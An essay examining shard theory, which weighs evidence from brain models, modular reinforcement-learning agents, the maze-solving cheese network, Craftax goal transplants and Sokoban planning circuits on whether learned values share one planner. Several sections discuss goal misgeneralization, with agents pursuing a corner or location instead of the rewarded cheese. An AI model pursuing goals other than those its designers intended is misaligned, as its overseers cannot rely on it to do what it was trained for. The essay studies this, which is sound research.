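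The part about moods is the weaker half of the argument, because even if all shards shared one store of memories, moods could affect choices in this way by changing the order in which memories are retrieved. Suppose the chooser takes whichever option first gets 5 points ahead. Two memories favor chocolate, its taste (3 points) and the comfort it gave on a bad day (3 points). Two favor the apple, the grandmother's pie (4 points) and feeling sluggish after chocolate (2 points). If a bad mood brings up the chocolate memories first, chocolate leads by 6 and is chosen before the pie is recalled. If a good mood brings up the pie and then the sluggishness, the apple leads by 6 and is chosen instead.

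The part about memory networks is harder to answer. If a shard consists partly of memories left by reinforcement, some of its information is stored in one place and absent from others. What Turner denied, though, was that shards have private models they can query in relative isolation. The memory that juice tastes sweet can supply evidence, but working out that a chair would help the child reach the shelf also takes knowledge of chairs, shelves and climbing. If the child can combine that knowledge with the memory of juice, something has access to both. A child who says "thank you" to get more juice has likewise combined the two memories in Sotala's example.

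The limited number of pipes is also a problem for the idea that shards are full subagents. If memory networks have to take turns, they can't easily develop rival plans at the same time. Byrnes reached a similar conclusion about thoughts in the cortex. So even if Sotala is right that shards have partly separate world models, the same account makes it less likely that they have separate workspaces. Pope and Turner also denied that shards have separate workspaces.

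We could test how separate the models are by teaching someone a fact in one mood and checking whether they use it in another. Suppose a child learns while upset that the juice has moved from the shelf to the fridge. If the child later goes to the fridge when cheerful, the shards active in each mood have access to the same fact. If the child goes to the shelf when cheerful and to the fridge only when upset again, Sotala's description would fit much better. Ordinary forgetting wouldn't produce this pattern, since the fact returns with the mood. Most people probably fall somewhere in between, with general knowledge available in any mood and some memories that are hard to recall outside the mood in which they formed.

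### Competing bids in the brain

Sotala based the bidding on a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. The striatum, which settles the lamprey's competing bids, is one of them. In this model, which Peter Redgrave and others developed, many brain systems send bids for or against actions. Connections loop back from the basal ganglia to these systems, so a successful bid also suppresses its rivals.

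Sotala's illustration is a diner at a restaurant in Jurassic Park. The hunger system's bids are winning, and this keeps the threat system quiet. Then two velociraptors come in through the window. The threat system's bid for running away becomes strong enough to win, the basal ganglia start to suppress the hunger system instead, and the diner jumps up. (It doesn't help, because velociraptors are faster.)

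Like shards, parts of the brain that respond to different situations compete for control of one body. As with the lamprey, though, this similarity is weak evidence about planning. The threat system is also probably largely innate, so it is a doubtful example of a shard.

Because of similarities like these, one reviewer concluded in a comment on Pope and Turner's original essay that most of shard theory is at least approximately true, but almost none of the true part is new. Researchers had already described it in work on multi-agent minds and predictive processing. The reviewer found most of the novel claims confused, including the claim that human values are inaccessible to the genome. (Turner had argued that genes can't directly wire in a fear of death, because nobody can predict where in the brain the learned idea of death will form.) The reviewer did credit the theory with catchy names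 and with bringing these ideas to the attention of people in AI alignment. But the new terms made the older research harder to find, and the reviewer suspected that people get more credit for reinventing an idea under a new name than for pointing to existing work.

Turner later wrote that he had felt "gaslit" by people who responded this way, saying that everyone already knew these ideas or claiming to have invented them long ago, when they didn't seem to understand them.

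The reviewer is right about bidding, dormant parts and conflicts between habits and goals, which all appear in Sotala's 2019 posts. Ainslie's theory of interests even includes the idea that reward creates the parts. But the older theories differ on whether the parts plan, so we can't use them to settle whether shards do.

### Agents built from separate needs

Researchers can also build an agent out of parts and compare it with an undivided one. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) gave simulated agents four internal levels to maintain, like the body's levels of water or sugar. Each level started at 0.5, had an ideal value of 5 and fell by 0.004 with every step. The agents moved around a grid where each of four resources was most plentiful in a different spot, so an agent that stayed by one resource let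 its other three levels fall. The agents had to learn as they went, over 30,000 steps.

One type of agent had a single network, which received reward for reducing an overall measure of how far the four levels were from ideal. The other type had four smaller networks, or modules, and each received reward only for its own level. Both types had about 1.09 million adjustable weights in total, and every network saw the same surroundings and all four levels. A network's output was a set of Q-values, which are estimates of how much future reward will follow each possible move. The modular agent added up its four networks' Q-values and usually made the move with the highest total:

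$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{i=1}^{4} Q_i(s, a')$$

Adding the modules' values makes compromise possible. Suppose going north is worth 10 points to the water module and nothing to the sugar module, going south is the reverse, and going east is worth 6 to each. The agent goes east, which totals 12 points against 10 for north or south. If it followed the single strongest bid, as the lamprey does, it would go north or south.

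A module's influence also grows as its level moves further from the ideal, because its reward is the drop in the square of that distance. Reducing the distance from 4.5 to 4.4 earns 0.89 points, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0.4 earns 0.09. The agent's internal state is therefore part of the context that activates a module, as hunger presumably is for a food-shard.

Reinforcement learners usually need to start with a period of random behavior, or they may settle on a poor strategy before trying a better one. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this period from 1 step to 10,000. The single-network agent did better with longer periods, but the modular agent needed only one step to match or beat the best single-network agents. This is likely because each module exposes the others to new situations. For example, when the water module takes the agent to water, the sugar module also learns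 what is there.

Halfway through another set of runs, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20, far above anything the agents had encountered. The modular agents kept the other three levels steady, but in the single-network agents those levels were thrown off and did not clearly recover. These results were averages over 50 agents.

That comparison may flatter the modular agent, because the single network received a reward based on

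$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} (5 - h_i)^4}$$

where $h_i$ is the current value of level *i*. Suppose all four levels are 1 point from ideal. Bringing one of them to within 0.9 points lowers *D* by about 0.09. Once another level is stuck at 20, the same improvement lowers *D* by less than 0.001, because that level now dominates the sum. The module responsible would earn 0.19 in either case. So the single network may have neglected the other needs partly because its reward for meeting them had almost vanished. A single network whose reward simply added up the four squared distances would have made a fairer comparison.

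The group's later *PNAS* paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested more environments and found that modular agents also coped better as the number of conflicting needs increased. It calls the modules subagents and suggests that the same advantages may explain why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves.

Each module has a goal in the sense that it learns from its own reward, but it has no world model and doesn't search for plans. It also barely looks ahead. In the 2022 experiments, each step of delay halved the weight of a reward, so a reward five steps away counted for only 3% of its value. If someone moved the water, the water module would keep favoring the old spot until it had learned otherwise. It is much closer to a cached value function than to a subagent that plans.

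The designers also divided the reward among the modules in advance. This setup is almost exactly Pope's imaginary three-layer network with perfect credit assignment. The experiments therefore show that competing parts can be useful, but not that training with a single reward signal would produce them.

Even simpler parts can make an agent look torn. *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* describes a toy simulation in which an agent made of simple attractions visits its goals in a regular cycle. When the simulation adds an object that attracts the agent mildly but constantly, the agent starts to zigzag and keeps returning to a goal it has just achieved. The parts only pull the agent toward things, though someone watching might suspect a struggle between rival planners.

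Dulberg and colleagues suggested that a learned arbiter, which adjusts how much each module counts, might work better than adding up the Q-values. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) uses an arbiter over several value learners to help an agent keep old skills while learning new ones. But its learners don't serve separate needs, so they resemble advisers with different experience more than shards with different goals.

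Other modular agents divide the work by function. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (2024) compares "holistic" agents with agents that have separate modules for estimating their situation, judging its value and choosing actions. The holistic agents, which mix these jobs, did worse in unfamiliar versions of the task, even with ten times as much training in one phase. They tended to rely on their own predictions when their observations were more reliable. This is a reason to expect one specialized world model that serves the whole agent, which fits the shared-planner reading better than a mind where every shard has its own world model.

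## What did the maze-solving network show?

Turner's team made the first direct search for shards inside a trained network, described in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). They found that a simulated mouse went for cheese in some mazes and a corner in others, and that they could partly redirect it by changing a single number inside the network. This is good evidence for goals that depend on context, but much weaker evidence about planning, because the team found no planner in the network, let alone one for each goal.

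### Cheese in one corner

The team studied a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which is about agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue something other than what their designers rewarded. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. During training the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze, but in testing it could be anywhere.

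The network has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by applying the same small filters at every position. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and chooses whether the mouse moves up, down, left or right or stays put. It has no memory of earlier steps, so it must do any planning from scratch each time, in one pass through the layers. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest route between any two squares. By the end of training, the mouse got the cheese nearly every time.

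Before releasing the results, Turner (TurnTrout) asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to divide their confidence between three possibilities: a single objective that the network plans over, several goals that context activates, and something weirder than either. One reader gave the single objective 0.5% and the weird option 99%. Another leaned toward several goals but also took the weird option seriously, since real networks tend to be messy.

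In the test mazes, the mouse often went to the cheese, often went toward the top right, and occasionally did neither. Even when it went toward the top right, it sometimes stopped well short of the corner. The team's first write-up, a blog post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, therefore warns that "get cheese" and "go to the corner" don't fully describe its goals.

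One commenter on the post pointed out that going to the corner wasn't the best policy in training, because a mouse that reached the 5 × 5 area still had to find the cheese there. If training simply selected the goal that earned the most reward, it should have produced a reliable cheese-seeker. A reader replied that hardly anyone holds such a strong view of training, since it would also imply that networks just memorize their training data.

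### When does the mouse turn off for the cheese?

The researchers ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the area where it was placed during training and the path forked, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate. Predictions that used three distances were 82.4% accurate, and the mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when each distance was small.

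| Distances used to predict the outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight line from fork to cheese | 81.7% |

Whether the mouse goes for the cheese depends most on how far the cheese is from the corner. In one maze the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

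Shard theory has a natural explanation. In training, the fork, the cheese and the corner were almost always close together. If a cheese-shard activates more strongly in situations that resemble those in which it was reinforced, it should be strongest when all three are close together. Before the project began, Turner had proposed checking for an effect of straight-line distance, so this was a prediction.

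Straight-line distance is interesting because it shouldn't matter to a mouse with a simple utility function. Suppose the cheese has a fixed value $U_c$ and the corner a fixed value $U_k$, and the mouse discounts each one for every step it takes to get there. It will then choose the cheese when

$$\gamma^{d_c}\, U_c > \gamma^{d_k}\, U_k$$

where $d_c$ and $d_k$ are the numbers of steps to the cheese and the corner, and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the cheese be worth 10 points and be ten steps away, while the corner is worth 6 points and is eight steps away. The cheese wins by 3.5 to 2.6. This comparison comes out the same whether the ten steps run along a straight corridor or double back so that the cheese is just behind a wall. The real mouse seemed more likely to go for cheese that *looked* close, even though the network receives the whole maze at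 once and the route was just as long.

This is also the least certain of the three effects. The two measures of distance from the fork to the cheese have a correlation of 0.89, so their effects are hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese did not reduce accuracy. The researchers also fitted the same three distances to 13 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with training areas of different sizes. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13 networks, but the straight-line distance had it in only nine. Turner later said he would not have made this effect a headline result.

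The team also proposed a utility function that could explain the two stronger effects. In this model, the mouse receives more value each turn the nearer it is to the top-right corner, plus a fixed amount when it stands on the cheese. It discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. Fetching cheese from the far side of the maze would then mean spending many turns away from the corner, while fetching cheese near the corner would sacrifice almost no value. The researchers doubted that the model would match the data in a detailed comparison, but thought it was worth considering fairly.

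The model fails only on the least well-supported effect, so the behavior at forks doesn't rule out a mouse with one slightly odd utility function. Following the mouse through a single maze would give better evidence, because it could show whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves. The researchers weakly suspected that these priorities do change.

### Eleven maps of the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, or activations, that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. Peli Grietzer looked through the channels one by one and noticed that channel 55 had positive numbers where the cheese was and negative numbers elsewhere. The team eventually found 11 channels that visibly followed the cheese when it was moved.

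To check what information these channels carry, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels' values with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, swaps with the cheese in the same place changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases. When the cheese was in a different place, the swap changed the move in 40% of cases. The channels therefore seem to influence the mouse mainly, but not only, by carrying the location of the cheese.

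The result was less impressive when averaged over every square of 30 mazes. Swapping in values from mazes with the same cheese location shifted the action probabilities by 0.88%, compared with 1.26% for random locations. For 11 other channels, the shifts were 0.60% and 0.54%, respectively. Turner had expected a bigger contrast. But most of a maze is corridor, so an average over all squares can hide a large change at the one important fork.

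In one experiment, the researchers changed one of the layer's 32,768 activations, setting a single point in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked well for targets near the route from the start to the top-right corner and less well elsewhere. For the largest mazes, one of the researchers guessed that editing about 11 activations would draw the mouse to the top-left corner half the time and to the bottom-right corner 14% of the time.

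Mini and colleagues measured success by the probability of each correct move along the direct route to the target, averaged as

$$P = \sqrt[n]{\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

where *n* is the number of steps. In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures sound high, but they are per step. A mouse that made each correct move with probability 0.7 would complete a ten-step route without a single wrong move only 3% of the time, although it could still arrive after some wandering. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

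### A motive or a belief?

A reader of the original post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of a motivation to seek cheese. Moving the cheese should change the mouse's *belief* about where the cheese is, so the channel might just encode that belief.

Another of the team's experiments supports this interpretation. They recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese while the mouse was at its starting square, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted it at every later step, the mouse mostly stopped going for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if there were no cheese. A vector computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Adding the vector had no effect. Grietzer suggested that subtracting it keeps the mouse from seeing cheese in one place. If the vector had represented how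 much the mouse wanted cheese, subtracting it should have worked wherever the cheese was, and adding it should have made the mouse accept longer detours.

In the most specific reply to the reader's objection, Grietzer said that the channels seem to start computations that each encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, whereas editing channels 55 and 88 has broader and very similar effects. If the 11 channels were just copies of one belief, we would expect editing any of them to have roughly the same effect. But the team didn't yet understand how the later layers use the channels.

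Another reply was that a motive must ultimately be made of parts that aren't motives. On this view, a cheese-seeking motivation is whatever part of the network draws the mouse toward a location that normally contains cheese, and the record of that location is one component. The reader accepted this but doubted that editing beliefs would be a good way to control a smarter agent, because we may not be able to predict what an agent that makes complicated plans will do with a false belief. The reader would reserve the word "values" for parts, if there are any, that give more reliable control.

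Whether channel 55 is a belief or a shard affects what we can conclude from the experiment. A false belief about cheese can move the mouse only if something later in the network makes it approach cheese. The edit therefore shows that such a mechanism exists, but if channel 55 is a belief, the shard is in the later layers, and the experiment reveals little about how it works.

### Several goals, but how many planners?

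A fixed tendency to go up and right could not have led the mouse around the walls to an edited target. The mouse also became less likely to set off toward the cheese when the researchers moved walls to lengthen the path without changing the straight-line distances. Its choices are therefore at least partly sensitive to where moves lead. We can't run the other half of that test, making the cheese worthless, because nothing in the picture could show the network that the cheese has gone bad.

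But the network could respond to walls in this way without comparing any plans. It may have learned, over 200 million training steps, which first move usually suits which arrangement of walls and cheese. That would be a cached skill with many varied triggers, and neither the action-bias reading nor the shared-planner reading would quite fit it.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a follow-up from July 2023, examined the last convolutional layer, just before the network chooses its move. Several channels there have a simple meaning, such as "go up" (channel 121) or "go right" (channel 73). The study used 1,000 large mazes in which the cheese was in its training area, the mouse was at the fork and channel 121 was strongly active. The path to the cheese led up in 99.5% of them, and the mouse almost always went up. In 1,000 similar mazes with the cheese elsewhere,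 the path led up in only 39%, but the mouse still went up in 95%.

The study tested whether the channel causes the movement by switching it off in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is usually a mistake. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. The author hypothesizes that many components each favor a direction, the final layers add up their contributions, and the mouse moves in the direction with the highest total. A commenter called this basically a shard theory picture.

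It certainly looks like bidding, but the bids are for single moves, and any network that chooses among moves must end with something that favors one of them. What happens earlier is more revealing. In the training area, channel 121 reliably indicates the way to the cheese, so the earlier layers must already have worked out the route, or at least its next step. In other mazes the same channel often indicates the way to the corner. This suggests that the two goals share some route-finding machinery, since a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker with separate planners would have less reason to use the same "go up" channel. (They could still share it as two drivers share a steering wheel.)

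Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, considered whether the corner is a subgoal on the way to the cheese. In one of their mazes, the mouse first moved away from the cheese and toward the corner. A mouse following a two-stage plan would turn toward the cheese once it reached the corner. They placed the mouse in the corner, with the cheese in the bottom left, and the network gave less than 10% probability to moving left, toward the cheese. This result counts against such a plan, though it comes from a single maze.

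These experiments provide fairly good evidence that context decides which goal the network pursues, but none that each goal has its own planner. The shared "go up" channel is mild evidence against separate planners. A full subagent would also need its own workspace, which seems unlikely in a network that starts from scratch at every step.

### How far does the cheese's influence reach?

In 2024 another researcher tested the mouse in a 15 × 15 maze with all the walls removed. Without cheese, the mouse headed clearly for the upper right only when near an edge or another corner, and it showed no clear direction in the middle. Placing cheese in various spots changed its behavior near the cheese but had almost no effect farther away.

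The researcher expected the later layers to stop representing distant cheese, perhaps suddenly, at the point where the network determines whether the mouse will pursue it. To test this, they trained probes, simple statistical models that predict a piece of information from a layer's activations. The probes detected the presence of cheese perfectly in most layers, wherever the mouse was, and were still right 90% of the time at the final output. Halfway through the network, a single well-chosen activation was enough to detect the cheese.

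The cheese affected the later layers most when the mouse was next to it, especially in a layer close to the output, and the effect had largely faded once they were about four squares apart diagonally. So information about the cheese is available almost everywhere in the network, but it changes the mouse's behavior mainly at close range. This fits a shard that draws on shared information and activates in a particular context better than it fits a cheese-subagent that keeps a private record of the cheese.

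An agent with a single utility function and steep discounting would also show a local effect, because it would care little about distant cheese. With the earlier discount of 0.9 per step, cheese worth 10 points is worth 8.1 from two steps away but only about half a point from 28. The probes can also detect information that the network never uses. The researcher acknowledged that a maze without walls is very different from anything in training.

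### Would a stronger agent simply seek cheese?

A commenter on the team's statistical work thought the network was too weak to tell us much about smarter agents. A stronger network might learn an explicit path-finding algorithm and reach the cheese nearly every time, and then "it seeks cheese" would be simpler and more accurate than any description in terms of shards. The commenter expected goal-based descriptions to become the better ones at or below human-level ability, in other tasks as well as mazes.

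Turner disagreed that the network was weak. It got the cheese almost every time in training, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. He thought explicit search was basically ruled out for this type of network, because search is very awkward to represent in deep convolutional layers. But he said agents made of shards can be very consequentialist, in that they can choose actions by their predicted results without running a neat search for whatever best serves one objective in every situation. He thought people and GPT-4 were both better described as having shards, and offered to bet on it.

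This distinction is useful because it separates planning ahead from having one constant goal. A mouse could plan every route carefully and still value cheese more in one part of the maze than another, or it could pursue one constant goal entirely by habit.

The commenter proposed training DreamerV3 on the same mazes to see whether it would reach the cheese more often than the original mouse, which reached it in about 69% of the test mazes in the team's first analysis. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3 as a general reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a learned world model. DreamerV3 doesn't run a hand-coded tree search while acting, but its actor network receives the world model's internal state as input.

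| Share of test mazes in which DreamerV3 gets the cheese | Commenter | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Above 69% | Expected it | Would not be surprised |
| Above 90% | Even odds | Would be somewhat surprised |
| Above 99% | About a 20% chance | Would be very surprised |

Turner added that he hadn't studied the algorithm, and that it would be a substantially different case if it planned with its world model while acting. Nobody appears to have published the experiment.

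A high score would have shown that this agent's goal generalized better, which is relevant to how unified agents become. It wouldn't have shown whether the agent pursued that goal by planning, because even a perfect cheese-seeker might have a single cheese-shard that is active everywhere and relies on cached routes.

The commenter also predicted that fairly small changes to the training would produce a pure cheese-seeker, for instance letting the cheese appear in 25 squares scattered across the whole maze. Turner thought that scattering the cheese had a good chance of producing something close to this, but he expected many other small changes to fail. Even a mouse trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 squares sometimes went to the corner instead of to the cheese. Langosco and colleagues similarly found that their agents kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until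 the training area was quite large.

The later paper *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a more systematic change, in which an adversary chooses the training mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result. A mouse that ignored the cheese would then meet many mazes where ignoring it leads to a poor result. In one variant, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the researchers make the dish especially prominent in the network's input to encourage the mouse to pursue it instead of the cheese. If prominence has this effect, predicting which shards will form requires knowing what was easy to detect during training as well as what earned reward.

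### Swapping goals in a larger world

Mazes offer few opportunities for long plans. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a post from 2025, examined an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, and many tasks depend on earlier ones. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The agent's network was a transformer, the type used in language models. It had about 5 million weights and was trained for a billion steps.

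The author first looked for a representation of the agent's current goal. Probes predicted well which item the agent would gather or craft next, but probes that received only the raw game state did just as well. The surroundings and inventory often make the next sensible action obvious. When the author used what the probes had learned to push the agent toward other goals, its behavior didn't change accordingly. This method therefore found no equivalent of channel 55.

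Changing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent further, rewarding each for just one thing, such as killing cows or making torches, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original agent as good at the new task as the copy. When the author transplanted the weights for two tasks at once, the agent usually pursued both.

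Tasks that call for similar skills, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, also shared many weights. When the author repeated the training for one task in five different sets of game worlds, many of the same weights changed each time, far more than chance would produce. These overlaps make it less likely that the transplants were arbitrary patches.

The author concludes that the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes" that researchers can partly redirect, but finds no sign of long-range reasoning that they could aim at any goal they choose. The new training may only have strengthened existing shards, such as a set of habits for gathering coal. The author also thinks the transplanted weights might instead evaluate actions by how well they serve a goal, and calls the evidence on this inconclusive.

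Making a torch takes several stages, since the agent has to bring wood and coal to a crafting table. If changing so few weights makes it do this reliably, most of the necessary skills must already have been in the network, available to more than one goal. As in the maze, this suggests shared abilities with goal-specific influences added to them, though shared habits would look much the same as a shared planner. The failed probes don't settle this question either, because they could only have found goals stored in a simple, linear form. Other researchers have found a planning algorithm inside a game-playing network that no one had designed to plan.

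## Do trained networks learn a planner, and is it shared?

A network can learn to plan from reward alone. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays the game very well. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning, which here means that its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step. Its three layers run three times before each move, and unlike the maze-solving network, it carries its internal state from one move to the next. It solves more levels if it has to look at the first picture for several steps before moving. That suggests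 planning, but a large collection of learned habits might also benefit from extra computing time.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside such a network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For each square of the board, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given the board itself. Across a whole board, the predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the network had to wait five steps before acting, these paths became more accurate during the wait.

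To test whether the network uses these paths, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They edited its activations to remove the short route from the plan and add the first step of the long one, then counted how often it solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions. They tested 200 levels of each type and edited each of the three layers in turn.

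| Which route they lengthened | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's walk | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's path | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The edits changed the rest of the plan too, so the network seems to have replanned around them.

In an earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles before it touches a box. Its plan changes 60% faster while it is circling than at other times, so the circling probably gives it more time to plan.

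### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board's layout. The researchers inspected every channel and found 59 that store future moves, which they call path channels. A high number at a square in a "push right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Some channels store moves for roughly the next ten steps and others store later ones, so a plan can send two boxes through the same square in different directions.

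The plan starts as a few active squares next to the boxes and targets. Small filters, called kernels, then extend it. In simplified form, let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the strength of the plan to push right from column *x* and row *y*, and let *d* be the same for pushing down, with rows numbered from the top. One round of forward extension is roughly

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = w_s\, r(x-1,y) + w_t\, d(x,y-1) + o(x,y)$$

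A box pushed right from the square on the left lands on this square, and so does a box pushed down from the square above. In either case, the plan can continue to the right. The weight for going straight, $w_s$, is larger than the weight for turning, $w_t$, so plans tend to turn only when they can't go straight. The last term, $o$, comes from the board and is negative at obstacles. Other kernels extend plans backward from the targets in the same way, and a plan is complete when its forward and backward parts meet.

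These kernels contain part of a world model because they encode where a push moves a box. The negative numbers also encode that boxes can't move through walls.

The negative numbers also prune plans that fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a box can go right with strength 0.8 or down with strength 0.5. Channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so "right" wins and the plan grows that way. Three squares later the plan runs into a wall, where the network puts a negative number. The backward kernels carry this number back along the path, one square at a time, until "right" falls below 0.5 at the box. "Down" then takes over, so the network backtracks without a separate record of where the fork was.

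Other channels copy the finished box plan, shifted by one square, because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. A last group picks out the agent's next step.

### Breaking the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by damaging the parts it describes. First, they erased what certain channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

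They then edited the channels at 10,000 moments from ordinary play to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels, but only 53.2% of the time with the agent's own movement channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Editing the channels for the next step worked about 99% of the time, but this is less informative because any network that acts must have something that determines its next action.

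In a more specific test, of pruning, the researchers made the negative numbers at a wall positive in one level, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit in cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had faded next to a negative number. It kept the plan from fading 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

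Understanding the algorithm also helped them repair it. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans faded before they reached the target. Strengthening the kernels that maintain and extend plans by a factor of 1.2 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level it had failed to solve before. The algorithm's main components also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

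It is less clear whether the network compares whole plans. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 study shows two routes from one box active at once, with the stronger suppressing the weaker. The network is comparing routes in a sense, but it doesn't simply pick the shorter one. In one test, the researchers started it off with two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one. When they stopped the longer route one square earlier, the network chose the shorter one.

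Although each step reduces the reward, the path channels don't seem to represent that penalty. The network usually takes short routes because the planner usually finishes them first. An observer would reasonably say that the network prefers short routes, but the preference comes from how the planner works rather than from scoring routes by length. The planner also has a small action bias. When a path down and a path to the right are equally good, the network favors down because of a slight difference in the kernels' weights.

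### One planner for every box

The network uses the same kernels to plan for all four boxes and all four targets, which looks like a shared planner. Of Ruthenis's three places for a planner, this fits best with one separate from the shards. However, the designers built in much of this sharing. The network applies the same filters at every position, so it could hardly have learned one planner for boxes on the left and another for boxes on the right.

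Where the network was less constrained, it did separate some of the planning. The agent's walking routes have their own channels, with their own kernels for extending them. Reward can therefore produce two similar planning mechanisms in one network when there are two kinds of route to find. The two work together, since one finds a path for the box and the other gets the agent into position.

The greater limitation is that the network has only one task. Every box is worth the same, so the network never faces a choice like the one between juice and company. We could train a similar network on red and blue boxes, rewarding it for red boxes when the floor is gray and for blue boxes when it is white. If both colors used the same path channels and the floor only changed which boxes started a path, the two values would share a planner. If each color had its own path channels and kernels, the values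 would look more like two shards that can each plan. Mixed levels could then show what happens when the two values conflict.

Taufeeque and colleagues also can't yet explain how the network decides which box to work on. The agent sometimes saves walking by moving one box part of the way, working on another, and then returning to the first. If different boxes had different values, bids would presumably matter most in choosing between them.

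The findings may not carry over to other designs either, though Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a second game, a small version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban network without recurrent memory. Turner thought the maze-solving network's convolutional design basically ruled out explicit search. The result from the Sokoban network without recurrent memory weakens that argument, although it doesn't show that the maze network planned.

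### Is written reasoning a shared planner?

Language models are a better place to look for competing values, because one model can be cautious, obliging or blunt depending on the conversation. When a model writes out its reasoning, every later step can draw on the text so far, so we might think of this text as the workspace of a single planner. Tendencies that depend on context would then make some next steps more likely than others, much as the juice-shard bids for plans that lead to juice.

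The forum thread *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* raises the subject but does not propose this picture. One participant suggests connecting the theory to personas, the characters or styles that a model can take on. The participant who thinks the theory fits current models says it describes animals better than adult humans. That participant also expects smarter networks to represent reward as a concept they could aim at.

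A shared text doesn't guarantee a shared planner, since two people with different aims can take turns writing on one whiteboard. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that written reasoning resembles a conversation. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and to ordinary models built from the same base models, then had another language model label the resulting texts. DeepSeek-R1's texts were 21 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to shift between perspectives, and QwQ-32B's were 38 points more likely than its counterpart's. These differences are adjusted for the greater length of the reasoning models' texts.

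Kim and colleagues also trained small models with reward only for correct answers in the right format. The models began to question themselves and switch perspectives, though they were not rewarded for this. Models first trained on conversations improved faster than models first trained on monologues.

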